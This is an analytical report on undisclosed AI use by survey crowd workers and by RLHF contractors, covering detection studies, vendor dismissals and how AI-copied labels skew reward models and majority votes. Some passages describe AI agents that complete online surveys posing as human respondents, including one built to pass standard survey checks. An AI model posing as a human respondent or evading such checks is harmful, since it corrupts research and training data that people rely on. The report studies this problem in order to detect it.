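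The self-reports suggest that asking workers not to use AI also made them less candid about using it. With no hurdle, a direct request lowered the share who admitted using AI from 15.8% to 3.0%, but lowered the classifier's estimate only from 27.6% to 24.0%. A buyer who asked workers about AI use before and after a ban might wrongly conclude that the ban had almost ended it. Workers who knew that researchers were tracking ChatGPT use on these platforms were no less likely to use it, perhaps because they risked nothing by doing so.

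### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

Janet Xu, Simone Zhang and AJ Alvero asked about 800 Prolific users whether they used chatbots to answer open-ended survey questions. Zulkey (2024) reports in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* that nearly a third said they had, but less than 10% did so very often. Their most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts, and many blamed unclear instructions. Many of those who never used AI said it would be cheating.

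*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a lower figure for a single sitting, based on keystroke logs. Across three studies between May and July 2025, about 9% of 928 Prolific participants submitted answers consistent with AI use, despite measures to deter it. A tool in the survey page flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, and the researchers then checked by hand whether each person could have typed it. Some of the 9% may have got their answers from another person, since flagged participants were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with someone else in the study.

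In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, paying $1.25 a person. All participants lived in the United States and had approval rates above 98%. Using paste logs and self-reports, Xu and Malkin found signs of AI use by 4 of 50 people (8%) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (84%) on Mechanical Turk. The samples are small, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance.

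The approval rate was the platforms' main mark of quality, but on Mechanical Turk it no longer distinguished one worker from another. Some workers may also have been using approval rates that other people had earned. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that Leib Litman, a co-founder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker identities on Facebook. In Xu and Malkin's sample, 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so some of them may have been working together.

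### AI agents that need no person

An AI agent can complete a survey in a web browser on its own. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study funded by Prolific, looked for such agents among 5,200 respondents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk and under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 other suppliers. The study's summary gives a range of 11–16% for Mechanical Turk.

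Even there, the flagged answers probably did not come from chatbots. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three AI chatbots that the researchers tested on the survey outperformed humans on nearly every measure. Andrew Gordon, the lead author and a Prolific employee, thinks the answers came from the crude scripted bots that have troubled online surveys for decades.

Prolific has a commercial interest in a reassuring result. In the company's own trial, its detector caught all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. False alarms would only have raised the study's result of under 1%, but that figure could be too low if the detector misses agents unlike the five in the trial. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who declined to join the study, pointed out that nobody outside the company can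 test the detector.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed a set of AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people whom the researchers tested in person. The Association for Psychological Science gives the rate as 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk. If the tests caught every agent, correcting for that 2.4% rate of false alarms would reduce Prolific's figure to just under 4% and Mechanical Turk's to about 39%. The two studies differ by several percentage points on Prolific, but both found Mechanical Turk far worse.

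In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested how commercial agents would handle their survey. They ran Claude, Gemini and Perplexity through three versions of it, using three different prompts and ten attempts at each combination. The agents completed 63 of the 270 runs. Gemini completed none because it inferred from the consent form that the researchers wanted answers from real people. On the ordinary version, 38 of 90 runs were completed, compared with 7 of 90 on the version with a request not to use AI. Disabling copy and paste stopped Perplexity entirely but had no effect on Claude, which entered text another way.

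The survey also asked whether the participant had used AI, and the answer was yes in 61 of the 63 completed runs. A plain request and question therefore worked better on these agents than on people. This result depends on how the companies had trained their products at the time. In 2025, Westwood built an agent that passed the standard survey checks, and someone who completes surveys for profit could presumably do the same.

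### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Platform and date | Task | Counted as AI use | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summaries | Wording typical of AI | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | Summaries | Wording typical of AI | 33–35% |
| Zulkey | Prolific, reported in 2024 | Surveys in general | Any past use, self-reported | Nearly a third |
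| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Prolific, May–July 2025 | Open-ended answers | Pasting or too few keystrokes | About 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July–August 2025 | Short survey | Repeated pasting or self-report | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, July–August 2025 | Short survey | Repeated pasting or self-report | 84% |
| Retraction Watch | 12 suppliers, reported in 2026 | Survey | Agents only | Under 1% |
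| Retraction Watch | Mechanical Turk, reported in 2026 | Survey | Agents only | About 16% |

The amount of AI use depends most on the platform. Using the same task, pay, date and method on both platforms, Xu and Malkin found ten times as much AI use on Mechanical Turk as on Prolific. Two years earlier, the estimates for the two platforms had been close. This change would fit a market in which buyers and honest workers had moved to a better platform and left the worst workers behind, but two small studies with different tasks and methods aren't enough to show that this happened.

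Estimates of AI use among the same workers can differ by a factor of two or more depending on the detection method. Among workers in the 2023 trial who were neither asked to avoid AI nor hindered from using it, estimated use was 27.6% by classifier, 15.8% by self-report, and 10.9% by two tell-tale signs (impossible speed and text from ChatGPT's interface). The tell-tale signs rarely produce false positives but miss many users, so 10.9% is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

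A chatbot saves more effort on a tedious task, such as condensing a medical abstract, than on one that takes a sentence, such as saying how one feels about drones. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of this evidence, puts reported use in text-rich crowd work at close to a third. But longer tasks do not always lead to more AI use. When Xu and Malkin doubled the length and pay of their Prolific survey, they flagged one person in 50 for AI use instead of four in 50, a difference that could easily be chance.

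The later figures for Prolific are lower, even though chatbots have become better and far more popular since 2023. The change of task and method probably accounts for much of this. Prolific has also introduced a check for AI-written answers that researchers can switch on.

Counting workers who have ever used AI also gives a much higher figure than counting AI-assisted answers. If a third of workers use a chatbot on a quarter of their surveys, about 8% of responses involve AI. The self-reported figure of a third and the keystroke figure of 9% may therefore describe much the same behaviour. A count of agents leaves out people who ask a chatbot for help and submit the answer themselves. The Prolific-funded study also found evidence of this, especially on open-ended or difficult questions.

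That last group matters more to a buyer of feedback than the agents do. Based on the later Prolific figures, a buyer who recruits there for a short written task might expect about one answer in ten to involve AI, well below the 40% at which the invented market failed. In Mechanical Turk's last years, most of the work there may have been careless.

### Higher scores and less variety

AI-made answers often look better than human ones. In the keystroke study, flagged participants outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person above about 93% of people if scores follow a normal distribution. In the summary experiments, summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-made kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31% for those it labelled human. Earlier work had found that this measure correlated with people's ratings of quality.

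The AI-made summaries were also more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27% for the human ones. Xu and Malkin saw a similar pattern when they asked how drone operators should handle people's data. Suspected AI answers covered a median of four themes and the rest only one, but the suspected AI answers resembled one another more closely. Nearly 30% of the human answers included a request that operators delete the data, compared with 11% of the suspected AI answers. A buyer who reads the answers one at a time would probably prefer the AI's. The buyer would notice the loss of variety only by comparing many answers, and could not detect the drop in deletion requests without human answers for comparison.

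AI-made work is an unusual kind of lemon because a buyer who pays for quality, as judged by a reviewer, may pay a premium for AI use.

Some evidence points the other way. In Xu and Malkin's surveys, only 67% of suspected AI users answered a reading-comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the rest, even though every chatbot the researchers tested got it right. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people use a chatbot for the written questions and click through the multiple-choice ones carelessly. People flagged in the keystroke study also gave less consistent answers on questionnaire scales, which fits this explanation. But 41 of Xu and Malkin's 46 suspected AI users came from Mechanical Turk, while nearly everyone in the comparison group came from Prolific, so the difference in comprehension may have more to do with the platforms than with AI.

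Measures against AI use can also make the work worse. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the published version of the nine-condition trial, reports that directly asking workers not to use AI lowered the share of keywords kept by 5.8%. The researchers suspected that workers became wary of lifting phrases from the abstract, which is a legitimate way to summarise. Hurdles had no such effect in that trial, but when Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste for a separate group of 51 people on Mechanical Turk, about 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question or "traffic jam" to one about data policies. Fewer participants showed signs of AI use, though at least 27.5% still did, and Xu and Malkin could no longer record pasting, which had been their best way to detect it. They advise researchers to leave copy and paste switched on and to log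 it.

If the workers on a platform have little interest in the task, blocking AI may just replace bad AI answers with careless human ones, though the careless ones are easier to spot.

### What researchers do when they suspect AI use

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. A hundred had used crowdsourcing to collect free-text answers, and 44 of those had noticed AI use. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed it. People worried about the problem were probably more likely to respond, so 44% may be too high for the field as a whole. Of the hundred, 58 had used crowd workers to evaluate the output of AI models and 38 to help train models, which are the kinds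 of work this report covers.

The 44 relied mainly on an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, with 28 mentioning each. Five used automatic detectors. Speed is a doubtful sign of AI use. In the nine-condition trial, workers who admitted using AI took 22% less time than those who didn't, but Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else.

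Nearly all of the 44 had expected AI use before they began, and about three-quarters of those had taken precautions, most often warnings and attention checks. Attention checks, such as "select 'disagree' below", catch people who are not reading, but a chatbot can easily pass them. Open-ended questions with an easy answer may work better. When Xu and Malkin asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected AI users called it a sphere or spherical, while 69% of the others said it was round or a circle.

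Of the 44 researchers who had found AI-made answers, 57% excluded at least some of them, 39% rejected submissions and 30% took no action. Six said they had kept such answers in their data without special treatment. A worker who used AI could therefore reasonably expect to be paid, even if the buyer noticed. Nine of the 155 researchers surveyed admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

### Labels that contain no text

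Nearly all these figures concern written answers. There appears to be no published estimate of how many preference labels collected on crowdsourcing platforms are secretly AI-made. Velutharambath and colleagues note that little is known about how AI use varies between types of task.

The share of AI-made work among summaries is a poor guide to the share among preference labels. The share could be lower for labels, since guessing is even quicker than asking a chatbot. It could also be higher, since comparing two long technical answers properly is hard work and a click contains no phrases that would reveal a chatbot's use.

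Experiments that openly give annotators AI suggestions show how they might use an AI's answer once they have it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a labelling task with 410 annotators, some of whom saw labels suggested by an AI model beside the text or already highlighted in it. The suggestions shifted people's labels towards the AI's. Because the researchers supplied the suggestions, the experiment does not show how many people would have used a chatbot on their own.

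The developer of at least one large preference dataset allowed annotators to consult AI models. The gold-set annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* could use search engines and many leading models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Guidelines explained how to use these tools for each kind of task, and annotators had prepared queries for getting a model's final judgment of whether a response was correct. The project prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons, where such help does the least harm. This use of AI was not deceptive, but it means that "human-verified" labels can come from people who had AI help.

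Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, point out that detectors built for text do not suit multiple-choice labelling. To detect hidden AI use there, they compare annotators' answers with one another and with an AI's. Every click also has a time stamp, but response times can mislead. One group of researchers suggested, from the pattern of response times in a Prolific dataset, that bots might be among their participants. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they concede that a critic had convincingly shown these patterns to be insufficient evidence.

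## What is known about contractors who train commercial models

Most of the workers in these studies did a short task for about a dollar and would probably never deal with the same researcher again. Contractors who train commercial models may earn $50 an hour or more, and they can lose weeks of income if a reviewer catches them using AI. But their tasks are longer and harder, so a chatbot saves them more effort. The crowdsourcing figures could therefore be too high or too low for these contractors.

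The newest figure for crowd workers comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026), which matched ChatGPT histories donated by workers who used the chatbot weekly to 712,930 submissions on a research platform. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it. That may be an underestimate, since workers who cheated heavily had little reason to donate their histories, and the histories would not show use of other chatbots. Half of the assisted submissions involved bounded responses, such as a choice from a list, which the platform's AI detector does not cover. Workers evidently use chatbots for such choices, so preference labels are probably affected too.

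### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

In September 2026 Cox reported that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed some of them for using AI to do their work. Cox drew on internal documents and interviews with three anonymous contractors, two of whom worked for Mercor. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for this. One contractor called AI use "the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP" and said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. The contractor who admitted to needing "a little boost" showed Cox what they presented as their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

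The documents ban AI for contractors and for the reviewers who check their work. Reviewers may not even use AI translation or the writing aid Grammarly. They also may not use AI detectors such as GPTZero, which the documents describe as unreliable. They look for repetitive words, too many em dashes and suspiciously fast work, and are instructed to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". Contractors also post examples in chat channels and ask one another whether an AI wrote them. "Usually the answer is yes," one told Cox, though these answers are only other contractors' opinions.

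The ban on detectors makes sense because, where AI use is rare, a large share of the work a detector flags was done by humans. But human reviewers also wrongly flag work as AI-made, and Cox's report gives no error rate for them. Reviewers also rely mostly on clues in written text, so these rules are much better suited to catching AI-made writing than AI-made labels.

Reviewers are not allowed to tell contractors why they suspect them of using AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide. The rule also makes it hard for innocent contractors to defend themselves. Vendors do sometimes wrongly penalize workers. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes documents Scale AI had left open to the public, which listed some workers as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned".

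The ban is broad enough to cover a reviewer who forms their own opinion and then corrects the grammar with Grammarly. This breaks the rules, but the buyer still gets the human judgment they are paying for. Some contractors may have been dismissed for this kind of use.

The contractor who chose answers at random, or picked the worst on purpose, was a fourth source. Cox does not say that the sabotage happened on an OpenAI project. Reviewers looking for signs of AI would have found none in this person's work, since neither behavior requires AI.

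Some work on OpenAI projects depends heavily on human judgment. In Project Lily, which Cox had described a week earlier, contractors help train ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. If a contractor asks a chatbot whether a reply is too flattering, that chatbot may have the same fault. The conversations can also contain sensitive personal details, which the contractor would be sharing with the company that runs the chatbot.

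### Spam at Scale AI

The most detailed account of bad work at a vendor concerns Scale AI's work for Google. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an Inc. magazine investigation into Bulba Experts, a Scale programme whose contributors were supposed to be specialists. According to internal documents, contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors told Inc. that nobody checked whether people had the degrees clients required and that many spammers got paid. One who had managed a review queue said Scale once "dumped 800 spammers" into their team.

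Scale's countermeasures were crude. Scale advised supervisors to check work with ZeroGPT, the kind of AI detector that the rules on OpenAI projects now forbid. Some memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan. A vendor that cannot tell good annotators from bad ones may screen by nationality instead, and so exclude honest annotators along with spammers.

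A Scale spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards" to remove spam before anything reached customers. The documents and this reply are compatible, since a vendor can receive a lot of spam and still deliver clean data. However, the former queue manager said there weren't enough people to track the spammers down. Neither side offers a check of the data Google received, which is the only way to settle how much spam got through.

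*The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a critical commentary from 2025, raises a different doubt about expert programmes. It cites a year-long investigation by the outlet Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly qualified recruits sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal pay. If so, a vendor's list of recruits is weak evidence of who produced a given label.

Vendors themselves sometimes don't know who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a black market in annotator accounts for Prolific, CrowdGen and Outlier, a Scale subsidiary. Outlier pays according to what is customary in each country, so someone in a poorer country can earn more by using an account registered in Europe. The buyer may be a careful annotator who wants better pay, but is not the person the vendor vetted.

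### Buyers who changed vendors

Some buyers have left Scale, though not always because of quality. In June 2025 Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale for a 49% stake. Perrigo (2025), in *How Meta’s $14 Billion Deal Upended the AI Data Industry*, reported that Meta's rivals then cut ties with Scale. They had a reason to leave even if the data was excellent, because a competitor now owned part of their supplier.

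OpenAI's case is less clear. The company said it had begun to move away from Scale AI before Meta invested in Scale, according to *OpenAI Begins ‘Phasing Out’ Scale AI, but It’s Not Because of Meta* (Johnivan, 2025). ForkLog's *OpenAI Ends Partnership with Scale AI Following Meta Deal* adds that OpenAI wanted suppliers who could support more complex models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI turned increasingly to newer vendors such as Mercor, even though Scale had been recruiting nurses and people with doctorates. This suggests that OpenAI wanted more expertise, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had found cheating.

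TechCrunch's *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* reports that, according to several sources, researchers in Meta's TBD Labs saw Scale's data as low quality and preferred to work with Surge and Mercor. Meta had good reason to want Scale to succeed, so its researchers were unlikely to say this for commercial advantage. However, the sources are anonymous, and "low quality" could mean careless work, the wrong experts or undisclosed AI use.

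These moves fit Akerlof's point that customers can punish a brand by leaving it. They also show that the punishment is slow, and that it is coarse because a buyer who leaves a vendor loses its careful annotators along with its spammers. The new vendor may have similar problems. Mercor was one of the vendors that Meta's researchers preferred in 2025, and a year later it employed two of the contractors in Cox's report on AI use.

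### Working conditions and effort

Contractors have more to lose than crowd workers only if they expect the work to last, and often they can't expect that. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person essay, the writer describes doing 20 unpaid hours of tests, then joining a project on which they were promised 20 hours a week for two months. The project provided 10 hours a week for two weeks and ended one morning without notice. Half of the writer's 40 hours, including the tests, were unpaid.

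Contractors have little reason to avoid using AI on a project that is short or could end at any time, even at a good hourly rate, because they would lose little future pay if dismissed. Suppose a project pays $50 an hour and reviewers catch one AI user in twenty. A contractor who expects to work the full 170 hours or so stands to lose $8,500 if caught, so using AI costs them $425 on average. If they expect only 20 hours, the average cost is $50.

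Time pressure makes the shortcut more tempting. Raters of Google's AI at the contracting firm GlobalLogic had to complete dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each, according to a Guardian report reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Their subjects included medicine, architecture and astrophysics. Ten minutes is not long to check whether an answer about astrophysics is right, though it may be enough to judge the tone. GlobalLogic later dismissed more than 200 contractors who worked on Gemini, again without warning, Deccan Herald reported. Some of them feared that they were training the system to replace them, which gave them little incentive to take care.

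Unclear grading also reduces the reward for careful work. If annotators can't predict which work a reviewer will approve, an extra half-hour of thought may earn them nothing. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the Communications Workers of America union, lists unclear evaluation metrics, inadequate training and unpaid training time among their problems. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, nearly all of whom had worked on language models, and also reports unpaid onboarding, as well as pay below the minimum wage. Both organisations campaign on such issues and may have heard mainly from dissatisfied workers, but these conditions would affect effort wherever they occur.

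Some vendors also monitor contractors' computers. A pseudonymous former Outlier worker, quoted in press extracts reposted by the forum user Infrapink, described software that took screenshots at random intervals. The worker had secretly used AI on training tasks before Outlier promoted them to a role that included catching others who did so. The worker said that managers wavered between "light tolerance" and an outright ban. This is a second-hand account from one person. If it is accurate, the inconsistent enforcement would undo much of the benefit of monitoring, because contractors respond to the chance of punishment as well as the chance of detection.

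### Pay and the lemons spiral

Pay varies widely. Scale's subsidiary Remotasks paid around one US cent for tasks that could take hours, while Outlier advertised $30 to $50 an hour for experts in biology or for coding in Spanish, according to *New Report by AFP* (2025). Some assignments reviewing ChatGPT conversations pay more than $50 an hour, according to *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, 2026). AI Productivity reports that Mercor has paid $150 an hour to a poet and up to $250 an hour to a dermatologist. Advertised rates for lawyers have reached $400 an hour.

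Buyers who pay rates this high do not seem to have given up on quality. Akerlof's market collapse requires good and bad sellers to get the same price, but here buyers pay far more for people with scarce credentials. The lemons problem can still persist within each pay grade, because two dermatologists at $250 an hour earn the same even if one of them asks a chatbot for the answers. Dismissal is also a weak threat to a lawyer with plenty of other work at $400 an hour, though it may matter more to a laid-off professional who could lose their main income.

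There is some evidence that pay for ordinary labelling has fallen, as it would in a spiral. In November 2025 Business Insider reported that Mercor had told thousands of contractors that a Meta project called Musen was over, and soon afterwards had offered them similar work on a project called Nova at $16 an hour, $5 less than before. Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* reported that Scale's contractors also complained of pay cuts and less work, and were increasingly leaving. It drew on internal messages and interviews with five current and former contractors.

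The lower pay and worker departures have simpler explanations here than a lemons spiral, though both are among its signs. Scale had just lost major clients because of the Meta deal, so it had less work to offer. Mercor could draw on laid-off professionals, some of whom Futurism describes, and a vendor with plenty of applicants can cut pay even when no one doubts the quality of the work. None of these reports describes buyers paying less because they suspected AI use, or careful contractors leaving before careless ones.

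Mercor's total payments to contractors, which data buyers fund, appear to be growing even as some hourly rates fall. AI Productivity reports that Mercor pays more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 contractors, or about $50 each. The Star reports more than $4 million a day for a similar number of people, which is more than twice as much each, and its figure appears to be the more recent. Contractors may be working longer hours, or a larger share of them may be highly paid experts.

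OpenAI has also tried hiring experts itself. The Deep View's *OpenAI skips data labelers for Goldman bankers* describes a project in which more than 100 former investment bankers earned $150 an hour writing prompts and building financial models. A developer that hires directly doesn't have to judge a vendor's honesty, but it must still judge the bankers' work.

### The vendors' case and the missing numbers

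Vendors argue that their experts are not comparable to an anonymous crowd. Mercor told Cox that it hires people for their "expertise and judgement", enforces its contractual ban on AI and invests heavily in detecting misuse. When it confirms that someone has used AI for a task, it immediately removes them from the project. That is much harsher than what happened on the crowd platform Guntuku studied, where workers who used ChatGPT almost always got paid, even when the instructions forbade it.

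In Guntuku's data, 5% of workers accounted for 64% of AI-assisted submissions. If AI use among commercial contractors is similarly concentrated, a vendor could remove most of the AI-assisted work by dismissing the heaviest users.

This makes it reasonable to expect less AI use among well-paid, closely supervised contractors than among Mechanical Turk workers. The case is weaker for vendors as a whole, because Scale's expert programme was also supposed to use vetted specialists, and former contractors say the vetting did not happen. A strict contract also doesn't help much if reviewers rarely catch people who break it.

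The dismissals don't show how common AI use is, because nobody has published how many there were or how many contractors the vendors checked. If vendors dismissed 200 people from a project of 10,000, 2% of contractors could have used AI and all been caught, or 40% could have used it and one in twenty been caught. Even the true share of contractors who use AI would not show how much of the work is AI-made. In Guntuku's study, the figures were 68% of workers and 1% of submissions. Anonymous contractors can establish that AI use happens and describe how vendors respond, but parts of their accounts such as "all the time" don't give a rate, and journalists who ask for stories of cheating are more likely to hear from people who have them.

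Vendors could estimate how much of their human feedback actually comes from humans much better than outsiders can, since they hold the submissions, the time records and in some cases the screenshots. No independently audited figure from any vendor appears to exist, so a buyer has to trust the vendor or check the work itself.

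## What AI-made labels do to reward models and evaluations

Buyers have no audited figure for the share of labels made with AI, so they have to consider how different shares would affect a model. The effect depends largely on whether the bad labels err in the same direction. Careless annotators make scattered errors, which mostly cancel out over many labels. Annotators who consult the same chatbot repeat its errors, and buying more of their labels does not remove those errors.

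### Random error and shared bias

Suppose a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a share e of the labels, scattered at random, record the opposite of what the annotator thought. The share of labels that favour A is then

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If p, the share of people who prefer A, is 80% and e, the error rate, is 20%, then 64% of the labels come from people who prefer A and recorded it correctly. Another 4% come from people who prefer B but chose A by mistake, so A gets 68% of the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's lead shrinks from about 1.4 points of reward to about 0.75, but A stays ahead as long as e is below 50%. Since half of all guesses match the annotator's real preference, annotators have to guess on 40% of items to produce an error rate of 20%.

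A developer who knows e can work back to the true share:

p = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

Here (68 − 20)/(100 − 40) gives 80% again. However, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) calculate in *Provably Robust DPO* that a training method with this kind of correction needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would if they were clean, which is 2.8 times as many at an error rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

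Shared bias is different. Suppose 60% of people prefer B, but a popular chatbot picks B only 20% of the time, perhaps because A is longer and more polished. If annotators take a share s of the labels from the chatbot, B wins

0.60(1 − s) + 0.20s = 0.60 − 0.40s

of them. When a quarter of the labels are AI-made, the two answers tie, and beyond that A wins. More labels from the same annotators only make the developer surer of the wrong result.

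Correcting for random error makes the estimate worse. If 40% of the labels are AI-made, B wins 44% of all labels. A developer who assumes a random error rate of 20% would adjust that 44% to 40%, which is further from the true 60%.

How large a human majority the chatbot can overturn depends on its share of the labels:

| AI-made share of labels | Human majority for B that it can overturn, if the chatbot picks B 20% of the time | The same, if the chatbot never picks B |
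|---|---|---|
| 10% | up to 53% | up to 56% |
| 25% | up to 60% | up to 67% |
| 40% | up to 70% | up to 83% |
| 50% | up to 80% | any |

If a chatbot produces one label in ten, roughly the share that the later Prolific figures suggest for written answers, it can change which answer wins only when human raters are almost evenly split. Such near-ties are common in preference data because both answers often come from the same model.

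Reinforcement learning can turn a narrow lead in reward into a large difference in what the model writes. In the standard formula, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also use, the ideal result of training gives each answer a probability proportional to

earlier probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets how closely training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the model was equally likely to write A or B, and β is 0.1. With purely human labels, B leads by 0.41 points and the model becomes 58 times as likely to write B as A. With 40% AI-made labels, A leads by 0.24 points and the model becomes 11 times as likely to write A. Actual training only approximates this formula, but it pushes in the same direction.

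*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about human raters who share working conditions. If those conditions push their choices in a consistent direction, a reward model is likely to learn the bias as if it were a real preference, and a larger dataset may not help. The evidence the paper cites on dataset size comes from other kinds of machine learning.

### Errors in tests of finished models

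The same arithmetic applies when annotators compare two finished models. Suppose people prefer a new model's answers to the old one's 55% of the time, while the chatbot that some annotators consult picks them only 35% of the time. If annotators guess on a quarter of the comparisons, the new model still wins nearly 54%, and the developer can confirm its lead by collecting more ratings. If they ask the chatbot about a quarter of the comparisons, the new model wins only 50% and appears no better than the old one.

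The error can also inflate the new model's evaluation score. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that companies may use people's choices between answers to train a model or only to compare models. If annotators consult the same chatbot for both jobs, the new model learns to write the kind of answers the chatbot picks, and then scores well in the evaluation for doing so. The developer mistakes the rising score for human approval.

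Developers can test a reward model by holding back some of their labels and checking how many it predicts, but this test can fail in the same way. In the example where 40% of labels are AI-made, a reward model that chooses A matches 56% of the held-back labels, and one that chooses B matches 44%. The test therefore favours the model that chooses A, although most people prefer B.

### Why a majority vote doesn't remove shared errors

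Collecting several labels per item and taking the majority works well against independent mistakes. Suppose seven annotators each pick the correct one of two answers 80% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is right 96.7% of the time.

Now suppose three of the seven copy the same AI model, which is also right 80% of the time. When the model is right, the majority is right if at least one of the four other annotators is, which happens 99.84% of the time. When the model is wrong, all four must be right, which happens 40.96% of the time. The majority is therefore right

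0.8 × 99.84% + 0.2 × 40.96% = 88.1%

of the time. If a fourth annotator copies the model, the copiers are the majority, so the accuracy of the vote drops to 80%. The buyer has then paid for seven opinions and got the accuracy of one.

| Annotators out of seven who copy one model | Majority correct if the model is right 80% of the time | Majority correct if the model is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
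| None | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Two | 94.2% | 96.8% |
| Three | 88.1% | 94.0% |
| Four or more | 80.0% | 90.0% |

In the last column, copying the model makes each copier's labels more accurate, but the vote with three copiers is still less accurate than with none. The model would have to be right about 95% of the time for three copiers not to lower the vote's accuracy.

These figures overstate how well honest annotators do, because honest annotators tend to find the same items hard and so do not err independently. The figures may also overstate the harm when the copiers use different chatbots, but probably not by much, because, as Zhang and colleagues note, AI models trained on similar data can give the same answer for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct.

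Most buyers collect closer to three labels per item than seven, so two copiers are enough to decide the vote. If a tenth of annotators copy the same model, at least two of the three do so on only 2.8% of items, and voting still works well. If a third of annotators copy it, that share rises to 26%. Copying also raises the agreement rate the buyer measures, because two honest annotators with 80% accuracy agree on 68% of items, while two copiers agree on all of them.

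### Experiments with random errors

Researchers have tested how much label noise preference training can tolerate, mostly by adding errors at random. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used a large reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences, so they knew the right label for every pair. They introduced errors into 5–50% of the labels and trained small language models on the resulting data to write summaries and dialogue. They measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original model.

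When error rates were below 30%, each extra 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20–30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, and did harm only when the labels were completely random.

Gao and colleagues tested three types of error, two of which fell mainly on pairs of answers of similar quality, and found no significant difference between them at the same error rate. None of the three consistently favoured a particular kind of answer, as a chatbot might, so the result is reassuring about careless labelling but provides little evidence about labels copied from one.

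Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs in which one review was clearly more positive. With clean labels, the model earned an average reward of 0.99. When they flipped 40% of the labels, the reward fell to 0.88 with direct preference optimization and to 0.78 with a separate reward model. Their corrected training method raised these figures to 0.99 and 0.94. The method assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, which is untrue when a chatbot errs on some kinds of answer and not others.

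### Finding bad labels in existing data

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for errors in HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic collected from crowd workers. They trained ten reward models on the same labels in different orders, then averaged their scores for each pair of answers. In about a quarter of the pairs, the answer the annotator had rejected got the higher average score.

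They then trained new reward models on different parts of the data. Models trained on the most doubtful fifth of the pairs did worse than guessing, and flipping the labels in that fifth improved the models. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) also reports that training on only the more reliable pairs gave better results than training on the full dataset.

This approach works when most labels are sound, because the bad ones then stand out. If annotators copy a chatbot often enough, reward models will learn the chatbot's preferences as the normal pattern, and the labels that stand out will be those from humans who disagree with it. Wang and colleagues also used validation data that GPT-4 had cleaned, so an AI helped decide which labels counted as errors.

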